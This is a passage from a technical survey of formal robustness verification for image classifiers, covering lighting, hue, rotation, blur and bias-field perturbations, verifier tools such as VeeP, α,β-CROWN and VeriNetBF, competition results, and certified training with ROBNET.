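| Lightness | Fully connected | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness | Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

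One unit of hue is 60° on the colour wheel. In the first row, the certified change grows from 0.2° with pixel ranges to 21° with the layer and 58° with splitting. The smallest failure is at 87°.

The layer's advantage in that row is a factor of about 110 over the first column, but part of this comes from a poor baseline. Giving each pixel its own range already accounts for a factor of 9, and the layer contributes the remaining 12. Across all the colour experiments, the layer certifies roughly 8 to 60 times as much as separate pixel ranges. (For the first row, the paper also lists a 51-fold improvement after splitting. The certified values give a factor of 35, and 51 fits the attack's value instead, so it is probably a slip.)

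No hue change up to the certified limit of 0.974 can fool the network, but one at the upper limit of 1.456 does. Between these limits, there is neither a proof nor a counterexample. The verifier's bounds may be too loose there, or the network may fail at a hue that falls between two grid points. Loose bounds seem the more likely explanation, since splitting has already closed most of the gap elsewhere. The certified hue change is 91% of the upper limit for the convolutional network and 97% for a road-sign network, but only 67% in the first row.

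The evaluation used "random targeted attacks", which suggests that each certificate rules out only one randomly chosen wrong class. Certificates against every wrong class would probably hold only for smaller changes.

For rotation, they combined pieces of 0.5° with 100 implicit parts each. Again these are averages.

| Network | One pass, no splitting | With both kinds of splitting | Smallest failure found |
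|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 1,024 | 0.627° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| Same, trained against pixel noise | 1.376° | 45.49° | 46.02° |
| Road signs, fully connected | 0.041° | 31.53° | 33.43° |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.006° | 14.81° | 37.53° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

Splitting greatly extends the certified range, but on CIFAR-10 more than half of the range up to the smallest failure remains undecided. In the second row, training against pixel noise more than doubled what one pass could certify because it made the network easier to bound. It didn't make the network more robust to rotation, and the advantage disappeared after splitting.

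Mohapatra and colleagues tested every whole-pixel shift and every square patch. The CIFAR-10 networks withstood average shifts of 2.8 to 4.5 pixels and patches about 3.3 pixels wide. Each test took under 1.4 seconds.

### Predicting how large the next piece can be

Splitting a range into equal pieces wastes time because pieces small enough for the hardest part of the range are needlessly small everywhere else. Repeated halving also wastes time, because it starts with pieces that are far too large to certify. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's VeeP system (*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, 2022) uses the results from recent pieces to choose the length of the next one.

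VeeP starts at the original image and works outwards. To choose the next length $\delta$, it predicts the lower bound on the margin that the verifier would return, $S(\delta)$, and the speed of the proof, $V(\delta)$, which is the length certified per unit of time. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that two simple curves fit the measurements well:

$$S(\delta) = a + b\,e^{c\delta}, \qquad V(\delta) = p\,\delta\, e^{-q\delta}.$$

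The speed first rises with length, because each run covers more of the range, and later falls, because the verifier needs more refinement steps. It peaks at $\delta = 1/q$. VeeP picks that length if the predicted margin there is positive. Otherwise, it picks the nearest length with a positive predicted margin.

Fitting the first curve takes three data points. One needs almost no computation, since at $\delta = 0$ the bound is the classifier's margin on the current picture. The other two come from the last two pieces, adjusted for the change in that starting margin. In an example with an ImageNet photograph and a target brightness shift of 0.2, the first two pieces have preset lengths of 0.0001 and 0.001, and VeeP predicts 0.0028 for the third. At that length, the full range would take about 70 pieces.

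A bad prediction slows VeeP down but can't lead to a false certificate, because a separate verifier, GPUPoly, has to prove every piece. When GPUPoly can't prove a piece, VeeP tries a shorter one, down to a minimum length of 0.00001. If that fails too, VeeP stops and assumes that a counterexample lies just ahead, though GPUPoly's bounds may be too loose.

In the main experiment, the target for each image was the smallest change at which a grid search had found a misclassification. Most runs were limited to 90 minutes on one graphics processor. On average, VeeP certified 96% of the distance to the target in 29 minutes. Splitting the range by repeated halving certified 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting it into equal pieces certified 73% in 62 minutes. These percentages are the average share of each image's range that was certified, not the share of images that were fully certified.

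The ImageNet experiments are the most demanding. AlexNetTiny has 444,000 neurons and AlexNet has 600,000. The results are averages over 50 images for AlexNetTiny and ten for AlexNet, with three hours allowed per AlexNet image on eight graphics processors.

| Network | Change | Distance to target | VeeP | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNetTiny | Brightness | 0.22 | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min |
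| AlexNetTiny | Hue | 0.99 | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min |
| AlexNetTiny | Saturation | 0.39 | 97% in 28 min | 79% in 69 min |
| AlexNetTiny | Lightness | 0.16 | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min |
| AlexNet | Brightness | 0.42 | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min |
| AlexNet | Saturation | 0.56 | 100% in 67 min | 52% in 165 min |
| AlexNet | Lightness | 0.32 | 93% in 162 min | 3% in 180 min |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the brightness result for AlexNet certifies a shift of nearly 100 steps out of 255. Certificates for pixel noise on much smaller images typically cover two steps. But the certified range extends in only one direction, so brightening and darkening need separate runs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trained both networks on adversarial examples, which tends to make networks easier to verify, and replaced a type of layer that GPUPoly couldn't handle. The brightness runs on ten images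 took more than 21 hours in total.

In a second experiment without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times faster than halving and 10.2 times faster than using equal pieces. It took 1.2 times as long as an idealised method that always used the best next length, so predicting the length better would save little more time.

VeeP handles at most two parameters. To certify brightness and contrast together, it covers the rectangle of parameter values with small squares. On a CIFAR-10 network with 311,000 neurons, certifying brightness alone took 8 minutes on one processor. Certifying both took 73 minutes on eight processors, even though the target range was smaller.

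### From two parameters to sixteen

Dividing the range of each of the sixteen coefficients of a third-order bias field into ten parts would give $10^{16}$ boxes, which would take a verifier more than 300 years at a million boxes per second. Halving each range once gives 65,536 boxes, which is manageable. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. A verifier can therefore split the ranges to some extent, as long as it cuts only the boxes that need it, along the coefficients that matter.

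α,β-CROWN cuts each unproved box in two, and the simplest rule is to cut along the longest side. In the published bias-field experiments, the constant coefficient has a range fifteen times as wide as any other, so this rule would halve it four times before touching the rest. If the transform layer rescales all the inputs to run from −1 to 1, the sides are equal and the rule has no preference. The choice of units shouldn't decide where to cut.

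A second rule avoids this. The symbolic lower bound on the margin is a linear expression, $a_1\theta_1 + \dots + a_{16}\theta_{16} + b$, and the verifier cuts the coefficient with the largest value of

$$|a_i| \times (\text{width of the range of } \theta_i).$$

This product shows how much the bound varies along each side, and rescaling an input doesn't change the product. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule, though it doesn't always help.

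The alternative is neuron splitting, which avoids the exponential growth in the number of boxes that *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes. But a network like AlexNet may have many thousands of undecided ReLUs, and each split directly settles only one of them, whereas splitting the input narrows the ranges of many neurons at once and often settles many ReLUs.

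To benefit fully, the verifier has to recompute those ranges for each box. In an example from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), this can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with three hidden layers, while reusing the old linear expressions over the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds. It isn't obvious which kind of splitting is better with sixteen inputs, but a verifier can use both. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for a different verification problem, estimates the benefit of each and makes the more promising split.

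Zhou and colleagues also found a way to get more out of a failed attempt. Suppose the two-pixel network has to withstand brightness shifts of up to 3. With the common rule for choosing slopes, the lower bound on the margin is

$$1 + \tfrac{7}{6}\beta,$$

which falls to −2.5 at $\beta = -3$, so the attempt fails. But the expression is positive for every $\beta$ above $-6/7$, which proves almost two-thirds of the range. The verifier can discard that part and keep only the shifts from −3 to $-6/7$. There the first neuron is always off and the second outputs at most 0.07, so the margin is at least 1.43 and the proof is complete.

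With several inputs, the unproved region usually isn't a box. Relaxed clipping, a simple version of the method, replaces the region with the smallest box that contains it. Complete clipping keeps the exact region and uses it to tighten the ranges of individual neurons, which takes longer.

Zhou and colleagues tested relaxed and complete clipping on three competition benchmarks that have few inputs and don't involve altered images. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, complete clipping cut the number of boxes from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a set of control problems, it cut the number of boxes by 96% but the time by only about a quarter. On the third benchmark, it halved the number of boxes but took almost twice as long as no clipping. Relaxed clipping was faster there than either complete clipping or no clipping. Across all three benchmarks,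 clipping let α,β-CROWN prove only one property that it hadn't proved without clipping.

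## What has been certified for large classifiers

Researchers have certified robustness to lighting changes and blur for networks with a few hundred to several hundred thousand neurons, and have run verifiers on networks with millions. These figures are hard to compare because a network can be large by one measure and small by another.

### Parameters, neurons, pixels and coefficients

A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights at every position in the image, so a larger image needs more neurons but no more weights. The number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, doesn't reflect this increase. ResNet18, a standard classifier with 18 layers of weights, has 11.7 million parameters at any image size. In its standard design, it has about 47,000 ReLUs for a 32 by 32 image and about 2.3 million, 49 times as many, for a 224 by 224 one.

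The number of parameters determines how much arithmetic one pass through the network takes, but symbolic bounds lose precision mainly at undecided ReLUs, whose inputs could be either positive or negative under the perturbation. A larger image adds ReLUs, and with a pixel-norm ball it also adds input variables. A third-order multiplicative bias field, however, has sixteen coefficients at any resolution.

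Four sets of networks from the 2022 verification competition, listed by Müller and colleagues, show that these measures are only weakly related.

| Network | Parameters | Neurons | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, chosen pixel values | 138 million | 13.6 million | 1 to 95,000 |
| ResNet "super", pixel-norm ball | 31.6 million | 68,836 | 3,072 |
| ResNet "large", pixel-norm ball | 15.2 million | 286,820 | 3,072 |
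| CIFAR-10 network, bias field | 363,000 | 45,000 | 16 |

The "super" network has twice as many parameters as the "large" one and a quarter as many neurons. Both classify small colour photographs into 100 classes. With a radius of 1/255 and no splitting, symbolic bounds certified 27.5% of test images for "super" and 29.9% for "large", so neither parameter count nor neuron count is a good predictor of the certified percentage here. Training matters more. In the work that produced these networks, models trained only adversarially couldn't be verified, while models trained purely for certification could be verified even with interval bounds but were less accurate.

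### VeriNetBF

In 2021, *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* extended VeriNet, a verifier from Imperial College London, to handle bias fields. VeriNet computes symbolic bounds and passes the resulting linear description of the network to a linear-programming solver. If the result is inconclusive, it splits neurons and tries again. It chooses which neurons to split partly by how much each split would tighten the relaxations in later layers. It also searches for counterexamples by following the gradient.

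The extended tool, VeriNetBF, encodes the bias field as a layer in front of the classifier. It also adds input splitting, support for graphics processors, and a symbolic pass before the main analysis. Graphics processors suit bound propagation because most of the computation is multiplying large matrices. Verifiers commonly use a fast symbolic pass of this kind to find ReLUs that can't change state over the permitted range, so that slower methods can skip them.

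Having so few coefficients saves a lot of memory at this scale. For sixteen coefficients, a forward symbolic pass stores two expressions of 17 numbers for each neuron. With 6.5 million ReLUs, that is 221 million numbers, or about 0.9 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, even if the verifier keeps every layer in memory. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image varied independently, the same pass would need almost 8 terabytes. Real tools organise their bounds in different ways, but the difference in memory is large enough to remain.

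According to the abstract, VeriNetBF "can analyse" models with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and fastMRI, a collection of MRI scans from New York University. The model with the most parameters may not be the one with the most ReLUs.

"Analyse" is a weaker claim than "certify", because a verifier that finds a counterexample has also analysed the network, and arguably so has one that reaches its time limit. The abstract doesn't give the share of images certified, so its figures show how large a network the tool could process, but not how often it proved one robust. The 2022 competition provides separate evidence for small images, but its bias-field network has less than 1% as many neurons as the 6.5 million reported in the abstract.

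DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam write that, to their knowledge, nobody has studied the verification of medical imaging models under clinically motivated perturbations at a larger scale. They accept that their own models are small, which limits what can be concluded from their results about modern ones. The fastMRI experiments also bear on their claim, because VeriNetBF had already been applied to models trained on MRI scans, under the perturbation most closely associated with MRI.

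### The bias-field benchmark of 2022

The bias-field benchmark that the VeriNet team proposed for the 2022 competition uses a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers. Tools have five minutes per image.

Müller and colleagues don't state the number of pictures in their description of the benchmark, but it must be 72. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, which is enough for 72 runs of five minutes, and two tools each gave 71 accepted answers and one wrong one. The last column below is based on that total.

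| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 2 |
| VeriNet | 69 | 1 | 2 |
| MN-BaB | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| Marabou | 27 | 0 | 45 |
| nnenum | 4 | 0 | 68 |

Two verifiers, VeriNet and α,β-CROWN, each certified 96% of the images against every bias field in the range. This is the best independent support for the approach, because the organisers ran the tools themselves and the two verifiers come from different universities.

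The 96% isn't a certified accuracy, though. The benchmark's description omits how the proposers chose the pictures, how often the classifier is right on ordinary ones, and how they trained it. The training could account for much of the result. The shading is also mild at the benchmark's $\epsilon = 0.06$.

The low counts for Marabou and nnenum may partly reflect a lack of preparation, since neither team lists this benchmark among those it entered. MN-BaB's result is harder to explain. It came second in the competition overall and was the fastest tool on 17 of the 37 bias-field problems it solved, yet it left almost half the set undecided. Perhaps many pictures needed little or no splitting, and MN-BaB handled the others badly.

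CGDTest and VERAPAK, the two tools with 71 accepted answers, aren't in the table because they didn't prove anything. CGDTest uses gradient descent to look for a counterexample. VERAPAK, as its team configured it for the competition, tested individual points, and a convincingly fine grid in sixteen dimensions would have far too many to test. Under the scoring rules, an answer of "robust" is accepted unless another tool produces a counterexample. CGDTest therefore scored 731 points to α,β-CROWN's 736, even after a 100-point penalty. It gave 41 wrong answers across the whole competition.

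Results from the same competition suggest that having only sixteen inputs helped. The competition included fully connected networks for handwritten digits, with at most 1,536 neurons and 784 independent pixels. VeriNet decided 71 of the 90 problems on these networks, and 70 of 72 on the bias-field network, which has about 30 times as many neurons. The time limits were similar, at two to five minutes for the digits. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the networks, pictures and ranges all differ, but the results are hard to explain if the number of neurons is the main limit on a verifier.

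The bias-field benchmark seems to have dropped out of regular use. It is missing from the lists of benchmarks that the CORA and nnenum teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues) and that the ACT team entered in 2026 (Ladner and colleagues), although ACT's list still includes the VGG-16 benchmark from 2022. Teams can skip benchmarks, so the lists don't prove that the organisers removed it. VeriNet, which came third in 2022, isn't among the entrants in either year.

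### Blur on a ResNet18

Brückner and Lomuscio give a much fuller account of one network. They trained the ResNet18 from the standard TorchVision library on CIFAR-10 and chose 50 test images that the network classified correctly. For each type of blur, they let the strength vary from zero up to a limit. They ran their verifier, Venus, on a server with a 28-core processor. It computed symbolic bounds and split the range of strengths where necessary.

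The table gives the number of certified pictures out of 50. All the others have a counterexample, because no run timed out.

| Kernel size | Strength up to | Box blur | Camera shake at 45° | Sharpening | Average time, box blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 96 s |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 40 | 46 | 184 s |
| 5 | 1.0 | 22 | 26 | 43 | 237 s |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 158 s |
| 9 | 0.6 | 37 | 35 | 43 | 300 s |
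| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 17 | 40 | 158 s |

(The paper prints total times without a unit. They are almost certainly in seconds, and the last column divides them by 50.)

A box blur averages a square of neighbouring pixels. The network withstands it at up to 20% strength on 46 of the 50 pictures, whatever the kernel size. At full strength with a kernel nine pixels wide, it withstands the blur on only 10. Blurring a picture 32 pixels wide that much is a severe change, and a person might not recognise the object either. Sharpening does far less damage. Brückner and Lomuscio attribute this to blur destroying information, while sharpening emphasises edges and texture.

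The 9-pixel runs took longest at medium strength because those cases need the most splitting. At low strength a proof is usually easy to find, and at full strength a quick search can find a counterexample for many images.

Brückner and Lomuscio conclude that kernel size and strength affect a model's "verifiability" much more than the model's size does. With the widest box blur at full strength, Venus certified 9 of 45 problems for their digit networks, which have 512 to 1,536 neurons, and 10 of 50 for the ResNet18, about 20% in both cases. The average time was under 2 seconds for the digit networks and 158 seconds for the ResNet18. There were no timeouts, so the counts measure robustness rather than how hard the networks are to verify.

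The older method, based on pixel ranges, certified none of the 50 pictures at any kernel size. Venus found the counterexamples in under 3 seconds each on average. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, who invented the older method, had already had trouble with small classifiers. With the smallest kernel, they certified at most 30% of pictures, and in the worst case none. Each end of a pixel's range is a value that some kernel can produce by copying the darkest or lightest neighbour. But one kernel usually can't do this for every pixel at once, and the method allows a different kernel for each pixel.

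These are good results for a network with 11.7 million parameters, but they are limited evidence about large classifiers. On pictures of this size, the standard design has about as many ReLUs as the bias-field benchmark. Each blur also has a single parameter, and its range is far easier to split than the ranges of sixteen coefficients. The kernel experiments don't show that Venus could certify this ResNet18 against bias fields, or against the same blurs at 224 by 224 pixels.

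### Faster bounds for deep networks

When a proof needs many boxes, the time for each box matters. In 2025, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues made the bounds faster to compute without loosening them, in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*.

The method computes backward bounds faster. To bound a neuron, a verifier writes the neuron's value in terms of the previous layer, replaces each ReLU there with the straight lines that bound it, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It does this for every neuron whose ReLU might change state, so for a wide layer in a deep network it must carry a very large table of coefficients back through many layers.

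Often the answer is clear long before the calculation reaches the inputs. In the paper's example, one neuron deep in the network adds the outputs of two ReLUs. Neither output can be negative, so the sum can't be either, and the ReLU that follows is always active. The verifier can stop there and drop that neuron's row from the table. A neighbouring neuron that computes the negative of the same sum isn't settled yet, so its row must be traced further back towards the inputs.

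The verifier generally checks each partly finished expression by substituting quickly computed bounds from an earlier forward pass. If the resulting lower bound is zero or above, the neuron's ReLU is always active and needs no relaxation, so a tighter bound on its input would not help. Because the checks take time, the verifier uses a rule of thumb to decide when to make them.

Kouvaros and colleagues evaluated the method on vision models with 92,000 to 21.8 million parameters. It gave little or no improvement on small models and up to 40% on ResNet18 and ResNet34. They describe the method for independent pixel noise, but it applies equally to a classifier with a transform layer in front.

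If the 40% is a saving in time, a verifier can examine about 1.7 times as many boxes in the same time. Halving the range of one coefficient in every box doubles the number of boxes, so the saving isn't quite enough to allow one more round of halving. It does help with problems that the verifier was already close to finishing.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Most image problems in the recent competitions perturb pixels rather than lighting. They still include the VGG-16 set from 2022, when α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the set's properties and found a counterexample to another. The original problems perturbed between one and more than 95,000 randomly chosen pixel values. The 2022 set did not include complete pixel-norm balls because the competition's software couldn't read such large specification files.

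A bias field on VGG-16 may still be out of reach, even though its sixteen inputs are close to the easy end of that range, because it affects far more neurons in the first layer than a single pixel does. That layer applies 64 filters to windows of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one value affects at most 576 of its 3.2 million neurons. The constant coefficient of a bias field changes every pixel that isn't black, and with it almost the whole layer. So although the number of inputs is a fair guide to how well splitting will work, it poorly predicts how many ReLUs the verifier will have to relax.

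Some verifiers give weaker guarantees on larger networks than on small ones. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has an extra method for larger networks and inputs, but Kaulen and colleagues note that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. The choice of verifier makes a large difference even on small models. In DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam's tests, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 71 problems that Marabou had left undecided, 62 of them by finding a counterexample.

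A change of file format in 2026 may be more useful for lighting problems than any of these results. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original version of VNN-LIB, the language used to specify the competition's properties, couldn't express general linear constraints. Version 2.0 was designed to remove this and other limits, and every benchmark in the main track is now available in it. The standard format should now be able to express a cap on a bias field's gain at every pixel. It's unclear whether the tools can use such constraints, since some of them fell back on the old format when they encountered constructs they didn't recognise.

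Since 2026 the organisers have also required counterexamples to satisfy the original input limits exactly. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the limits, to allow for rounding, so one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, with both counted as correct. This problem can be worse for transform networks than for ordinary ones, because small errors in the coefficients add up. If each of the sixteen coefficients is too large by $\delta$, a white pixel in the far corner changes by $16\delta$.

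### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the picture, and it applies the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. A bias field can go in front of a transformer, as with any classifier, so the only difficulty is bounding the transformer's outputs.

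Straight lines can enclose these operations, and according to their developers, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support transformers. Branch and bound can eventually reach exact bounds on a ReLU network, because fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network linear. A transformer would still contain products and exponentials, so splitting tightens the bounds but never makes them exact. PyRAT's developers therefore claim completeness only for ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN can also split on other non-linear functions, which tightens the bounds for the same reason that splitting a ReLU does.

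ACT entered the 2026 competition, which included a set of vision transformers dating from 2023. A tool can support a type of network and still be far from certifying a large network of that type.

Geometric changes have been tested on much larger models. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a tool called GeoRobust to examine 18 ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers. For ResNet50, the tool could find the worst geometric change "with high precision" in a few seconds on average. They also found that models with more parameters tended to be more robust, and that adding depth helped more than adding width. Like lighting changes, geometric changes have few parameters, so the speed is encouraging. However, locating the worst case precisely in practice doesn't prove that nothing worse exists,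 and these results don't cover shading.

None of these studies reports a deterministic bias-field certificate for a vision transformer or any other large image model in current use, though a recent certificate may exist. The nearest results are VeriNetBF's 2021 analyses of ImageNet networks and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's 2022 one-parameter brightness certificates for AlexNet. An ImageNet ResNet18 would be an obvious next test. Its 2.3 million ReLUs are well within the size that VeriNetBF could process five years ago, but it is unknown whether the bounds over sixteen coefficients would be tight enough to prove anything.

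## Training classifiers so that bias-field certificates succeed

How tight a verifier's bounds are depends partly on how the classifier was trained. Unlike ordinary training, certified training tightens the bounds, because it minimises a quantity that includes a bound on the worst case.

### Putting the worst case into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network favours wrong classes. The ordinary loss is an average over unaltered pictures. To make a network robust to bias fields, Henriksen and Lomuscio set a harder goal:

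$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a \in A}\, L\big(N_w(T_x(a)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ are the weights of the classifier $N_w$, $T_x(a)$ is the picture $x$ shaded by the field with coefficients $a$, $A$ is the box of permitted coefficients, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pictures and their correct classes $y$. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted field. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so training must use an estimate.

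An attack can underestimate the worst loss that a bias field can cause, because it may not find the worst field. Bound propagation gives an upper bound on that loss, so if the bound is small, the worst loss must be small too. Certified training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus this bound.

### Training on shaded pictures

A simpler approach is augmentation, which adds altered images to the training data. NiftyNet, a now-archived software library for medical images, includes a layer that applies random bias fields. One user reported that the layer's default coefficients might be too large, so choosing a range is a problem here too.

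Adversarial augmentation searches for harmful bias fields instead of drawing them at random. Computer Vision News (2020) reviewed one such method, which uses the uneven intensity of MRI scans to create realistic adversarial examples. The X-ray attack by Tian and colleagues could generate training images in the same way.

Both kinds of augmentation can make a classifier more robust, but training covers only finitely many fields from a continuous range. Henriksen and Lomuscio add that adversarially trained networks often resist the attack used in training better than they resist other attacks.

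A network can also be robust and still very hard to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial pixel noise of up to 2/255. It classified 88.67% of ordinary pictures correctly and withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 72.41%. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds for each, and it certified none. If the attack results are roughly right, about seven of the ten were robust but the verifier couldn't prove it.

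### How ROBNET trains a network

ROBNET is Henriksen and Lomuscio's tool for certified training against bias fields. For each picture in a batch, it goes through these steps:

1. It puts the picture's transform layer and a clipping layer in front of the classifier, whose weights all the pictures share.
2. It bounds the input of every ReLU over the whole box of coefficients, and uses these bounds to choose the straight lines around each undecided ReLU.
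3. It works backwards through those lines from the class scores to the coefficients, which gives an upper bound on the robustness loss.
4. It runs the classifier on the unaltered picture to get the ordinary loss, and adds the two losses.
5. It works out how the total depends on each of the classifier's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total over the batch.

For a picture whose correct class is $y$, the robustness loss is

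$$L_{\text{rob}} = \sum_{j \neq y}\; \max_{a \in A}\; \max\big(0,\; s_j(a) - s_y(a)\big),$$

where $s_j(a)$ is the score of class $j$ under the field $a$. With $\bar L_{\text{rob}}$ as the upper bound from step 3 and $\kappa$ as a chosen weighting, the total is $L_{\text{std}} + \kappa\, \bar L_{\text{rob}}$. A picture that the bounds already certify contributes nothing to the second term, so training concentrates on the others. ROBNET also leaves out the robustness loss for pictures that the classifier gets wrong even without shading. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that both choices improved the results.

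The tool has two variants, which differ in step 2. The interval variant (RSIP-IBP) uses interval bounds for the inner layers, as an established method for pixel noise does. The symbolic variant (RSIP-SSIP) uses forward symbolic bounds, or the interval bounds wherever those are tighter. The reason for adding the symbolic variant is the theorem that interval bounds are the same for a brightness shift as for independent pixel noise of the same size.

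The two-pixel network with brightness shifts of up to 1 shows what this does to the loss. Interval bounds put both hidden sums between −1 and 2, so the verifier has to relax both ReLUs. With the common rule for choosing slopes, the backward pass gives

$$1.5 + h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 1 + \tfrac{7}{6}\beta,$$

which falls to −1/6 at $\beta = -1$. The interval variant would record a robustness loss of 1/6 and start changing the weights. With symbolic bounds, as before, only the first ReLU needs a relaxation. The margin is then at least $1.5 + \beta$, which is never below 0.5, and the loss is zero. The network is in fact robust to these shifts, so the interval variant would be correcting a fault that doesn't exist.

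In the published experiments, each network first trained normally for 200 passes through the data (epochs). The permitted range then grew evenly from zero to its target over 100 epochs, and training continued for another 100 epochs at lower learning rates. Starting from zero makes sense because an ordinary network's bounds over a wide range would be too loose to guide the training.

### What the symbolic bounds cost

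Henriksen and Lomuscio count the cost of the symbolic variant in ordinary forward passes through the network:

$$n_b + 2n_i + 3,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of output bounds and $n_i$ the number of inputs. The backward calculation takes one pass per bound. The forward symbolic bounds take $2(n_i + 1)$ passes, as before, and the last pass is for the ordinary loss.

A third-order multiplicative field has sixteen coefficients, so with ten bounds the total is $10 + 32 + 3 = 45$ passes. Using the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture as inputs would take 6,157 passes, so the method is practical only because a bias field has so few parameters. Interval bounds take about two passes for any number of inputs, so the interval variant takes roughly 13 in total.

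The measured times, in seconds per epoch on one graphics processor, show a smaller gap from ordinary training.

| Network | ReLUs | Ordinary training | Interval variant | Symbolic variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 6,000 | 29 | 99 | 138 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 62,000 | 30 | 97–137 | 253–273 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 230,000 | 31 | 149 | 703 |
| Brain scans | 311,000 | about 5 | 59–63 | 136–145 |

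The symbolic variant takes 23 times as long as ordinary training on the large network, though the paper emphasises the medium network, where it takes 8 to 9 times as long. Ordinary training takes almost the same time for all three CIFAR-10 networks, probably because most of that time goes to fixed work such as loading the pictures. On networks large enough to keep the processor busy, the ratio of the two training times should be closer to the one the formula gives. For the large network, 200 epochs of robust training take about 39 hours.

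Kouvaros and colleagues list ROBNET's training as an application of symbolic bounds, and expect their faster backward calculation to help any method that uses such a calculation. The gain for ROBNET's training would be limited, because the backward calculation accounts for only 10 of the 45 passes.

### Results on photographs and brain scans

Henriksen and Lomuscio trained a separate network for each range $\epsilon$ of multiplicative third-order fields. For photographs, they used CIFAR-10 and the medium network (2.5 million parameters). For scans, they used 7,023 brain MRI slices in four classes, at 128 by 128 pixels, and a network of 17 million parameters. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with $\kappa = 1$ for the photographs.

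| $\epsilon$ | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, interval | Photographs, symbolic | Scans, ordinary | Scans, interval | Scans, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 41.2 | 71.3 | 78.5 | 89.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 64.9 | 75.1 | 17.4 | 92.1 | 96.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 70.2 | 1.4 | 71.2 | 94.0 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 96.6 |

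Robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures. At $\epsilon = 40$, the ordinary network classified 82.9% of the photographs correctly, the symbolic one 76.6% and the interval one only 46.3%. On the scans, the figures were 97.8%, 97.4% and 87.4%. The symbolic network's accuracy was about six points below the ordinary network's on photographs and almost the same on scans.

The weighting $\kappa$ should control this trade-off, but it had little effect on accuracy in the range tested. Raising it from 0.25 to 4 increased the symbolic variant's certified accuracy on photographs from 58.6% to 66.1%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 77.2%. The interval variant did best at $\kappa = 1$, and at $\kappa = 4$ both of its figures were lower. The paper's headline claim of "up to 31%" higher certified robustness compares the best weighting for each variant, 66.1%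 against 35.2%, so it means percentage points. (A summary paragraph in the paper says that the interval variant generally did better. The tables show the opposite, so this must be a slip.)

The gap between symbolic and interval bounds was wider for larger networks. From the small CIFAR-10 network to the large one, certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 40$ rose from 56.4% to 65.9% with symbolic bounds and fell from 41.2% to 34.3% with interval bounds. This is expected because the error in interval bounds compounds from layer to layer, though the large network has far more neurons as well as more layers.

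Differences of two or three points probably mean little. On the scans, the symbolic network trained for $\epsilon = 40$ had a certified accuracy of 96.6% at that range. Because this range contains the one for $\epsilon = 20$, the network is also certified on at least 96.6% of scans at $\epsilon = 20$, which is more than the network trained for $\epsilon = 20$ achieved.

### What the values of ε can mean

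Henriksen and Lomuscio's results confirm that the values of $\epsilon$, which have no stated unit, can't be literal coefficient ranges. If they were, then at any $\epsilon$ of 1 or more, all sixteen coefficients, including the constant one, could be 0, so every picture's perturbation set would contain the same black picture. A classifier assigns that black picture to only one class, so only pictures of that class could be certified. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so certified accuracy could be at most 10%, far below the reported 62.9%.

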